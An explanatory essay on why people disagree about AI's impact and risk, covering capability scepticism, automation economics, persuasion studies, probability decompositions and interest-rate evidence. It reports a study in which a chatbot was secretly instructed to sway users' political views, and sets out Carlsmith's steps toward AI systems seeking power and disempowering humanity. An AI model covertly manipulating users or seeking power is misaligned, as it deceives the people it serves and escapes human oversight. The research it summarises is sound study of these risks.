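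People who take both extremes seriously are the hardest to classify. Amodei has written at length about both the end of most cancer and the loss of human control. In September he called AI's exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"* (2026). A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued the opposite, saying "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Even Andreessen sounded uncertain in 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported that he thought AI could lead either to a paradise without labour or to an authoritarian world.

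Averaging makes such people look like moderates. Suppose one person gives a 45% chance to paradise, a 45% chance to catastrophe and a 10% chance to AI changing little, while another is certain that AI will change little. If paradise counts as +1, catastrophe as −1 and little change as 0, both forecasts average 0. But the first person should be willing to give up a great deal to make catastrophe slightly less likely, while the second has no reason to give up anything.

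## Can AI be both overrated and harmful?

Critics like Karpf argue that AI is both dangerous and much less capable than its makers claim. This sounds contradictory to people who are impressed by AI, because a machine that doesn't work shouldn't be able to do much damage. The science writer Dan Kagan-Kans makes a related complaint that many people on the political left dismiss language models as machines for producing plausible text. If AI is fake, he writes in a passage quoted in *Nothing To See Here*, "nothing needs to be done except dispel the myth that it is real". He fears that people who believe this won't be ready if AI does take jobs on a huge scale.

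Whether the two views conflict depends on the harm. It is a contradiction to say that AI can't do an accountant's job and also that it will soon do the job so well that accountants will be out of work. But someone could consistently say that AI can't do the job and that an accounting firm which believes it can will send its clients the wrong tax bills.

### Which harms need AI to work?

| Claimed harm | What has to happen | Does AI have to work or fail? |
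|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | AI does most jobs about as well as people do, for less money | Work |
| Mass persuasion | AI changes the minds of a large part of the population | Work |
| Powerful cyberattacks | AI finds and exploits weaknesses that defenders have missed | Work |
| Wrong decisions | People trust AI's answers more than the answers deserve | Fail |
| Wasted investment | AI earns much less than investors expected | Fail |
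| Worse services | Organisations replace people with AI that does the work less well | Fail |

Capability sceptics can easily believe that AI will do harm by failing. If AI is overrated, people are probably trusting it too much and investing too much in it. The author Cory Doctorow, for example, thinks AI is overrated and expects the end of the investment boom to make the financial crisis of 2008 look like "a golden age", according to Gizmodo's *AI Won’t Replace Jobs, but Tech Bros Want You to Be Afraid*. Such a crash would be worse if more people believed in AI beforehand.

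Harms that depend on AI working well are harder to reconcile with scepticism. A sceptic who warns of mass unemployment has to explain how AI will cause it if it can't do most jobs. Sceptics can sometimes avoid this problem by limiting their warnings to a specific capability. A system could be excellent at breaking into computers and poor at everything else, so Marcus didn't contradict himself when he agreed that the autumn's hacks were a "code red".

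### Trusting AI too much

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna make the best-known case that AI is both overrated and harmful. They call AI a "con" that makes a few companies rich by taking other people's creative work, data and labour, and by replacing good services with poor imitations. They approve of some uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan to examine closely. But they think exaggerated marketing leads people to use AI where it isn't good enough.

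In most of their examples, someone oversells a system, other people rely on it, and somebody gets hurt. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters for a theft he had not committed. Software had searched 49 million photos and matched his driving licence to a frame of surveillance video. In 2017, the Israeli authorities arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook had translated into Hebrew as "attack them". Nobody had checked with an Arabic speaker. In 2023, a court fined the lawyer Steven Schwartz after he cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented.

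Not all of these cases show that the technology was bad. Even if face-matching software wrongly matched only one photo in a million, a search of 49 million photos would flag about 49 innocent people. The police went wrong by treating a possible match as good evidence of guilt.

Better AI might not reduce the harm from misplaced trust, because people may check it less. Suppose an AI system gets 200 out of 1,000 decisions wrong, and the staff, who know it is unreliable, catch 95% of the mistakes. Ten mistakes get through. A later version gets only 20 decisions wrong, but the staff have come to trust it and catch only a quarter of them, so 15 get through. These numbers are invented, but Epoch AI's staff found that some of the best current models' mistakes were hard to spot. Someone can worry about misplaced trust without being a capability sceptic.

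Some of the harms in *The AI Con* depend on AI working, but only at a narrow task. For example, high school students have harassed classmates using apps that "undress" a person in a photo. A capability sceptic can accept that these apps work, because making a fake picture takes far less capability than transforming the economy.

Bender and Hanna dismiss warnings of catastrophe. They describe a forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked everyone present for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI leading to disaster. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna consider such numbers a fantasy that makes the technology look powerful and distracts lawmakers from people like Williams. They told KQED that AI's boosters and its "doomers" are two sides of the same coin. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* made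 a similar argument in 2023, noting that Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had promoted fears of an AI apocalypse while building their reputations on grand promises about technology. But it conceded that both men might sincerely believe in the danger.

This may explain why some companies don't mind talk of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the talk is wrong. It also doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to ban the product. Bender and Hanna's dismissal of catastrophe depends on their low opinion of what AI can do, and they were writing in late 2024, before AI proved famous theorems and broke into well-defended networks. Bender still held that opinion in January 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quoted her as saying that what companies mean by AI is "venture capitalists, please give us money".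 The year's results have weakened her argument against worrying about powerful AI, but not her argument about Williams, because his arrest was wrong regardless of what other AI systems can do.

### So-so automation

Doctorow told Gizmodo, "I don't think AI can do your job", but added that bosses are desperate to replace workers with it. It isn't obvious why a profit-seeking company would do this. Some managers may believe the marketing, in which case they will probably regret the decision fairly soon.

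The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have described a more lasting way for mediocre machines to put people out of work, which they call "so-so automation". A company will replace a worker with a machine that does the same work even slightly more cheaply. The worker loses the whole job, but society gains only the small saving. Automation can also create work, because lower costs let companies cut prices and sell more, and customers can spend what they save on other things, but a small saving creates little work in this way.

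Imagine a call centre that employs 100 people at $40,000 a year each. It could replace half of them, who cost $2 million, with either of two machines:

| | So-so machine | Excellent machine |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | 50 | 50 |
| Yearly cost of the machine | $1.9 million | $0.2 million |
| Yearly saving | $0.1 million | $1.8 million |
| Salaries the saving could pay elsewhere | 2.5 | 45 |

Both machines put 50 people out of work, but the excellent one saves enough money to employ almost as many elsewhere. The table is a simplification, because part of a machine's cost pays the people who build and run it. Still, workers as a group may be worse off with a machine that is barely good enough than with an excellent one.

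The so-so machine could even make society poorer. Suppose it handles 200,000 calls a year and each takes the customer three minutes longer than before. Customers lose 10,000 hours a year, or $150,000 if their time is worth $15 an hour. That is more than the company saves, but the company bears none of this loss unless customers leave. Competition should limit the damage where people can easily switch to another company, but it can't do much where they have no choice, as with a tax office, or where they find out too late that the service is bad.

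So-so automation is hard to place in the table of harms, since the machine has to work well enough to be worth buying but not well enough to bring large benefits. AI can sometimes hurt workers even when it works less well than that. When Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023, one of their complaints was that studios planned to pay them a lower rate for "rewriting" AI scripts. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The AI Con*, the lower rate would have applied even when the changes were so extensive that the script was effectively new. The AI could therefore have lowered writers' pay by producing anything a studio could call a first draft, even if the script was unusable.

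Widespread so-so automation would produce a shortage of jobs and unremarkable productivity growth. The US figures for 2026 fit this pattern, but AI may not be the main cause of the shortage.

### Acemoglu's forecast of 2024

Acemoglu's low estimate of how much AI will add to productivity growth rests on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that gives the total gain from two numbers:

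gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) estimates that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, down from 0.71% in the April 2024 draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect only about 5% of output. A gain of 0.66% then implies that AI lowers the cost of the affected work by about 13% on average.

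Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early studies of AI at work covered tasks that are easy to learn, and he expected AI to save less on hard ones. In an easy task, such as transcribing a recording, it is clear what a good result looks like and how to get there. In a hard task, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person, success depends on the context and may not be apparent for a long time.

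AI Frontiers wrote in May 2026 that sceptics like Acemoglu were "winning on points". US Census Bureau data showed that fewer than 10% of businesses in most sectors had adopted AI, and there was no sign of a general rise in scientific productivity. But Acemoglu's forecast covers ten years, and most people who expect explosive growth don't expect it yet.

The inputs to Acemoglu's forecast now look too low, because models can do far more than they could in early 2024, including some freelance projects that would take a professional days. If AI affected 20% of tasks instead of 5%, with the same savings, the gain would be about 2.6% over ten years. If the savings also doubled, the gain would be about 5.3%, or roughly half a percentage point a year. That would be eight times Acemoglu's figure and very good news for most governments, but still far short of an industrial revolution.

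To get much more than that, AI would probably have to do new things instead of doing existing tasks more cheaply. Acemoglu accepts this. According to MIT Sloan's summary of his paper, the estimate would rise considerably only if AI affected a larger share of tasks or became better at discoveries such as new materials, drugs and services. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that AI can make discoveries, but proving a theorem is different from developing a drug, and it may be years before we know how much AI's discoveries are worth.

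### When harm adds to GDP

Acemoglu also estimated AI's net effect. Some new uses of AI will be harmful, but gross domestic product (GDP) still counts what people spend on them. If AI makes scams more convincing, for example, people may pay for better protection. Their spending adds to GDP, although they are no safer than before the scams improved.

Acemoglu estimated that harmful new tasks, such as creating more addictive and manipulative algorithms or more sophisticated security threats, could raise GDP by 2% while lowering people's welfare by 0.72%. Each dollar these tasks added to GDP would leave people worse off by the equivalent of 36 cents.

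These figures come from studies of social media. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu gives no reason to expect AI's harms to resemble those of social media, or to expect harmful new tasks to outweigh useful ones. It also points out that he leaves all new tasks, good and bad, out of his final estimate of productivity. This is a good reason to treat the 0.72% as an illustration, but GDP can still rise while people become worse off. People can also become better off with almost no effect on GDP, as when someone gets useful medical advice from a free chatbot.

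In late 2026, the size of these harms is as uncertain as it was in 2024. But we know much more about how well AI can manipulate people, which is one of the abilities the harms depend on.

### Do critics believe the advertising?

A manipulative AI is frightening only if it works, and the companies that sell AI are keen to say it does. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. Such critics accept a company's claims about its product but describe the result as a danger instead of a benefit. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes Vinsel's later complaint that academics who denounce technology's harms often prefer to study the latest hyped invention, which hardly anyone uses yet, over technologies that are hurting people now.

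*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies Vinsel's idea to software that claims to detect emotions. The US senator Jeff Merkley worried that such systems could help governments pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. But people don't all express an emotion in the same way, so the software can't reliably do this. A law based on the senator's worry might ban the software at protests but still let employers use it to reject job applicants. Such a law would also support the manufacturers' claim that their products work.

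Vinsel's complaint is fair when the product can't do what the seller says, but if it can, the critic has noticed a danger. Two sets of experiments from 2026 help to show whether the claims about persuasion are true.

### What the persuasion experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version of the study in which AI beat debaters and canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Elite debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did.

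AI seems to have won by giving people more information. It wrote nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

The number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false, predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell which claims were false. This supports Marcus's argument that an unreliable model can still be good at propaganda.

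When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Participants in these experiments had also agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when they haven't. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. At the end, some users of the ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

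Eight weeks of secret persuasion changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, though there was a small effect on a broader measure of opinion.

The chatbot had few chances to persuade people, because after five weeks only a third of the target group had encountered the subject. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject.

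Too few opportunities can't fully explain the result, however. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If hearing it had worked as well as the open conversation, support would have changed by about 11 points (0.51 × 21), but even the upper end of the margin of error was only 3.7 points. The arguments were probably too weak. The chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open chat. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

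Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, so secret persuasion might have even less effect on abortion or immigration. But they gave the chatbot cautious instructions and didn't train it to be more persuasive, as a determined company could. They also point out that an effect this small could matter in a close election.

Vinsel's complaint is therefore half right about persuasion. AI's ability to persuade is more than hype, since it has beaten some of the best human debaters in the world. But people who fear that a company could quietly sway a whole electorate assume that the strong effect of a long, open conversation carries over to everyday use. In this experiment, very little of it did.

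The stronger effect is more relevant where the persuader can start the conversation, as charities, scammers and political campaigns can. A campaign can text voters without waiting for them to mention politics. But voters can ignore the messages, and it is unclear how many would talk for 14 minutes, the typical time in the experiments, without being paid.

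## How much of a forecast of harm is a forecast about capability?

At Chuck Schumer's 2023 forum, people put the chance that AI leads to disaster anywhere between 0 and 90%. Someone who answered 5% may have thought that powerful AI would probably never arrive, or that it would certainly arrive and would probably be safe. Two people who gave the same answer for these different reasons would disagree about nearly all the reasoning that led to it, and different news should change their minds.

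### Splitting a forecast into its parts

Let T stand for the arrival of transformative AI by some date, and let "bad" stand for whatever outcome the forecaster fears, such as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The overall chance of that outcome is

P(bad) = P(T) × P(bad given T) + P(not T) × P(bad given not T)

The driver who might meet snow on the way to the airport used the same calculation. Capability sceptics give a low value to P(T), the probability that transformative AI arrives. People who agree that it is coming disagree about P(bad given T). P(bad given not T) covers harm from weaker AI, such as a plague engineered with a chatbot's help.

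Here are three invented forecasters, who agree about the danger from weaker AI:

| Forecaster | P(T) | P(bad given T) | P(bad given not T) | P(bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 2% | 24.4% |
| B | 20% | 25% | 2% | 6.6% |
| C | 80% | 7.75% | 2% | 6.6% |

For A, the sum is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2%, or 24.4%. B and C have the same total as each other, but for different reasons. B thinks transformative AI would be almost as dangerous as A does, but doubts that it is coming. C agrees with A that it is coming, but thinks it would be only about a quarter as dangerous. If a survey recorded only the total, B and C would appear to agree.

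A's total is 17.8 percentage points higher than B's. To see how much of this comes from capability, we can replace A's numbers with B's one at a time. If we lower P(T) first, the total falls by 16.8 points, from 24.4% to 7.6%, and lowering P(bad given T) then removes one more point. If we lower P(bad given T) first, the total falls by 4 points, and lowering P(T) then removes the other 13.8. The order matters because P(bad given T) affects the total less when P(T) is low.

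Neither order is more correct, so it is reasonable to average the results. On average, 15.3 points of the gap come from capability and 2.5 from the conditional judgement. About 86% of A and B's apparent disagreement about danger therefore comes from their disagreement about whether transformative AI will arrive.

A and C disagree just as much, but they give transformative AI the same chance of arriving, so their disagreement comes entirely from how dangerous they think it would be. Charts of AI progress might persuade B of A's view, but they would not persuade C. In one study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics and worried experts were more like C and A respectively, since both groups expected powerful AI.

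### When progress turns an optimist into a pessimist

Suppose B and C would both oppose AI development if they thought the chance of a bad outcome was above 10%. Both put the chance at 6.6%, so they support it. Then, after a run of impressive results, both come to think transformative AI is more likely than they had thought.

B's total rises by 2.3 percentage points for every 10 that B adds to P(T). It passes the 10% limit when P(T) reaches about 35%, and it is almost 24% when P(T) is 95%. B is then about as worried as A was, without having changed their mind about how dangerous transformative AI would be. C's total rises only to 7.5% when P(T) reaches 95%. Progress alone can never raise it above the limit, because even certainty about T would bring it only to 7.75%.

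Bad news about safety would raise C's forecast of harm more than B's. If new experiments led both people to raise P(bad given T) by 10 points from their original estimates, B's total would rise by 2 points and C's by 8, which would be enough to turn C, but not B, against AI development.

Many people's views about harm from AI depend on how large they expect its impact to be. In Silver's chart in *On the Edge*, extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are equally likely if AI reaches level 10 on the Technological Richter Scale. A person who accepts those odds but thinks AI has only a 10% chance of reaching level 10 could put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. If they became sure that AI would reach level 10, their figure would rise to 50%.

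Zvi Mowshowitz worries about AI much more than most people do, but he is optimistic about it if its capabilities stay modest. If AI stops at level 7, he is more than 90% confident that the result will be at least substantially good. If it stops at level 8, he is more than 70% confident that the result will be extraordinarily good, and he thinks Silver's chart is too pessimistic about that level. He guesses Silver's odds for level 9 are about right, though he can hardly imagine AI reaching level 9 without soon reaching level 10. At level 10, he thinks the odds are "definitely against us".

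His main reason is that he expects competition to push people, companies and countries to hand more and more decisions to AI, because anyone who refuses will lose to those who don't. This could happen even if developers learned to make AI systems do exactly what their owners wanted. When he imagines humanity surviving level 10, several things usually have to go much better than he expects. He adds that much of his remaining hope comes from the possibility that he is thinking about the problem in the wrong way.

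So when Mowshowitz complains that most arguments for a good outcome are really arguments against reaching level 10, he is complaining about people like B. He lists more than thirty common arguments against transformative AI, including that AI will always be too unreliable, that it can only recombine its training data, and that intelligence doesn't matter much. He then lists thirteen kinds of argument that transformative AI would turn out fine, and only these bear on P(bad given T). They include claims that AI systems will be easy enough to align, that they could let us live because doing so would require so little of them, and that human extinction would be acceptable.

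The lists are hardly neutral, since Mowshowitz thinks most of the arguments are terrible and admits that many are hard to state without caricature. But in 2024 he took one sceptical argument seriously, that AI's capabilities might follow an S-curve, rising rapidly and then levelling off, and might already be near the top. The much longer time horizons and the mathematical proofs of 2026 make that harder to believe. Anyone whose optimism depended on it should now be more worried, unless they have another reason to expect AI's capabilities to stay modest or to think that transformative AI would be safe.

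### The sceptic's reply

B could fairly answer that the argument Mowshowitz is complaining about is a good one. Someone who lives hundreds of miles from the nearest volcano has good reason to expect that lava won't destroy their house, whether or not the house could withstand it. Similarly, if AI will probably never reach level 10, then the catastrophes that could happen only at level 10 will probably never happen, so the forecast depends on P(T) as well as P(bad given T).

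A sceptic can also object to how people choose T. One of Silver's two examples of level 10 is AI taking over humanity's dominant position. Anyone who assumes that AI has reached level 10 has therefore assumed a fairly high chance that people have lost control, so a 50% chance of disaster shouldn't be surprising. Carlsmith similarly notes in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that AI that disempowered everyone would count as transformative under Karnofsky's rough definition. He doesn't use that definition as his starting point because disempowerment is the result he wants to forecast.

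The formula is more informative if T describes what AI can do, as in Karnofsky's definition about jobs, because the catastrophe then isn't part of the assumption. But a sceptic about impact can now accept a high P(T) and still expect little harm, because they doubt that capable AI would have large effects. Their doubt now lowers P(bad given T) instead of P(T), although their view of the world hasn't changed. People therefore need to agree on a definition of T before comparing their numbers.

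The reasons for a low P(T) can also be reasons for a low P(bad given T). Suppose B thinks hospitals, courts and regulators will slow AI down. B would expect transformative AI, if it ever came, to arrive gradually, after decades of experience with weaker systems. That might well be safer than the sudden arrival A imagines. When A asks B to "suppose transformative AI arrives in 2030", A is describing a world in which B's theory has failed, so B may give a different answer than for 2070.

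Mowshowitz would reply that more time helps developers with alignment but doesn't remove the pressure to hand decisions to AI. This is a good reply to someone who thinks slow change is automatically safe, but a weaker one to someone who thinks it would give governments time to set rules for the competition.

A sceptic can reasonably give a low total probability of harm, but other people can't infer from that total alone what the sceptic would think if AI kept improving. They also need the sceptic's P(bad given T), preferably with separate figures for an early and a late arrival of T.

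### Carlsmith's six steps

Forecasters seldom publish the separate parts of their estimates, but Carlsmith did in 2021. He divided the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

His argument concerns AI systems with three features. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to know what they could do with power over people. The last column shows what his total would be if he were certain of that step and kept his other estimates the same.

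| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
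| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Only the first, P(T), is about whether AI will become capable enough, and Carlsmith puts it at 65%. Setting it to 100% gives his forecast for a world with capable AI, P(bad given T), which is about 8%. P(bad given not T) is zero because this kind of catastrophe can't happen without capable AI.

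Carlsmith's numbers from 2021 were therefore much closer to C's than to B's. He thought powerful AI would probably come. His total was low mainly because he thought developers might find it fairly easy to remove dangerous tendencies (step 3) and people might regain control after a disaster (step 5). Certainty about either step would have raised his total to about 13%, a much larger change than certainty about capability would have made.

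By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10%. Greater confidence in step 1 can't fully explain this, because even certainty about that step would have raised the total only to 8%. He must have become more worried about at least one later step, or about catastrophes that don't follow the six steps exactly, for which he had originally been inclined to add a percentage point or two.

Carlsmith's 65% for step 1 now looks low. AI has beaten elite debaters at persuasion and can break into well-defended computer networks, and both skills are on his list. But step 1 requires systems that could do almost all such work without people, and current models still need supervision in many kinds of work.

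The adjustment from 5% to 8% also assumes that the later probabilities stay the same, which they might not. Carlsmith's 40% for step 3 partly reflects the thought that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If the systems arrive in the 2020s, developers will have had far less time, so step 3 becomes more likely. A sceptic could argue in the other direction, because one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting step 4 was that the misaligned systems might have limited abilities, so the 8% still includes some doubt about capability.

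Splitting a forecast into many steps can make the total probability too low. People find it hard to fully imagine that all the earlier steps have happened, so they may underestimate the probability of the later ones. They are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the total. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The total was again about 5%, and it would be 7% if the first step were certain.

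He warns that he had become used to his original numbers, so this isn't an independent test. When he tried low and high values for all six steps, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. That uncertainty is much larger than the difference between 5% and 8%.

### What can interest rates reveal?

These values of P(T) are all people's judgements. Financial markets might provide another source, because investors lose money when they are wrong about the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the best place to look is the long-term real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation.

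They consider one future in which AI makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year and another in which AI kills everyone. Expecting either should raise real interest rates, because people who expect to be many times richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have even less. When fewer people save, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings.

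A standard formula in economics shows the size of the effect:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and g is the growth of consumption. As in Jones's model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If impatience is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. It rises to 31% if growth rises to 30%, but also if growth stays at 2% and people expect a 28% risk of extinction every year.

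A very high rate would therefore be evidence that investors expected an enormous impact, but it wouldn't show whether they expected a good one. In the first formula, it could raise P(T) without changing P(bad given T). Share prices are harder to interpret. The prospect of extinction should lower them, but faster growth could move them either way, because it raises both future profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount them.

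Chow and colleagues also tested the link between growth and real interest rates, which they measured directly using government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would, but surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries gave similar results.

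Long-term real rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument. They concluded in their original online post that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) was less cautious, citing a one-year real rate of 1.2% in May 2023 as "utterly at odds" with the arrival of artificial general intelligence within 20 years. A one-year rate is a strange choice because it mostly reflects what people expect over the next year. The more relevant 30-year rate was 1.6%.

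Even the 30-year interest rate is limited evidence of what investors expect. If investors think there is a 20% chance that in 30 years they will be dead, or so rich that a bond's payment is worthless to them, they should pay 20% less for a bond that makes a single payment then. That raises its yield (the yearly return from holding it) by only about three quarters of a percentage point. A 50% chance would raise the yield by about 2.3 points. Moderate interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't sure of either extreme, but investors could still think there is a substantial chance of one.

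### Could AI lower interest rates?

Several economists doubt that transformative AI would raise interest rates. In a model by Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero. Unlike the simple formula, this model has different kinds of households. If most of the gains go to people who own shares, everyone else may expect to become poorer and want to save more in safe bonds.

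Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar will probably matter less in the future. But if AI leads to treatments that add decades of healthy life, a dollar in 2045 might buy something that nobody can buy today, and people might save eagerly for it.

The most direct evidence also goes against the simple theory, which predicts that bond yields rise when a model is better than expected. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields before and after 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later.

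Andrews and Farboodi separated good news about progress from bad by checking whether Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later around each release. The fall in yields was concentrated around releases that moved the date earlier. It didn't depend on any two or three releases, and it remained when they controlled for other economic news.

In their version of the simple model, with γ at 2, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 points. Both readings are odd, because it isn't clear why an impressive new AI model would make investors expect less growth or fewer extremes.

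Other explanations fit better with ordinary ideas about AI. The gains might go to wealthy people who save a large share of their income, which would increase the demand for safe bonds. AI might also make government debt safer by improving the government's finances. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right. They conclude that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, but it is hard to infer P(T) from interest rates because good news about AI progress might lower rates or raise them.

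### What rates show now

Real interest rates have risen a good deal since 2023. The 30-year rate averaged 2.58% in December 2025 and 2.66% in April 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*). By August it was around 3%, close to its highest for 18 years (Robertson, 2026, *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). The ten-year real rate was 2.95% on 3 December, when the ordinary ten-year bond yielded 5.08% (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

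AI is part of the reason for higher interest rates, but partly through a different mechanism from the one in Chow and colleagues' theory. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Borrowing on this scale pushes up interest rates because the companies compete with other borrowers for savings. The borrowing shows that they expect data centres to be profitable, which is a much weaker claim than that the economy will grow by 30% a year. Robertson's sources also mention government deficits, expected increases in central-bank rates and relatively strong growth.

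Strategists at the bank ING tried to separate these causes. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that they attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expect more growth, and considered inflation and government deficits more important. Inflation may matter less than they thought, since Chinn found in *Is It Real?* (2026) that the rise in ten-year rates since late February was mostly in real rates.

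Halperin, one of the three economists who made the original argument, still thought in March 2026 that markets were not predicting transformative AI with much confidence. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he said that the 30-year rate was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within its historical range. He called the argument a "simple gut check" that rules out only the most extreme growth in the near future. He said that growth of 5% a year would be astounding but hard to detect in interest rates.

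Rates have risen further since then, but not enough to change that judgement. The 30-year real rate rose by about 1.4 percentage points between May 2023 and August 2026. If all of that rise came from fear of extinction or hope of unlimited wealth, the single-payment bond would imply about a one-in-three chance of either within 30 years. If only a fifth did, as ING's estimate for the recent rise might suggest, the chance would be about 8%. Even that is too high if investors merely expect AI to speed up growth somewhat.

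## Which question divides the experts more?

Interest rates give only a rough idea of what investors expect, and they can't show why investors disagree. Surveys can do better, because researchers can ask about AI's progress and its effects separately. Two studies have done this, and in both, people disagreed less about whether capable AI is coming than about what would happen if it came. In one, people worried about AI spent eight weeks arguing with sceptical forecasters about whether it will cause an existential catastrophe. In the other, economists and AI experts forecast how much AI will change the US economy.

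### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of several catastrophes by 2100. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups discussed their forecasts at length, but neither persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments for worrying, while others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

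In April and May 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy staff had recommended many of this group. A version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The study can help explain the disagreement, but it can't show how common each view is, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly.

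The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on an online forum and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's position. The organisers also asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of the sceptics attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

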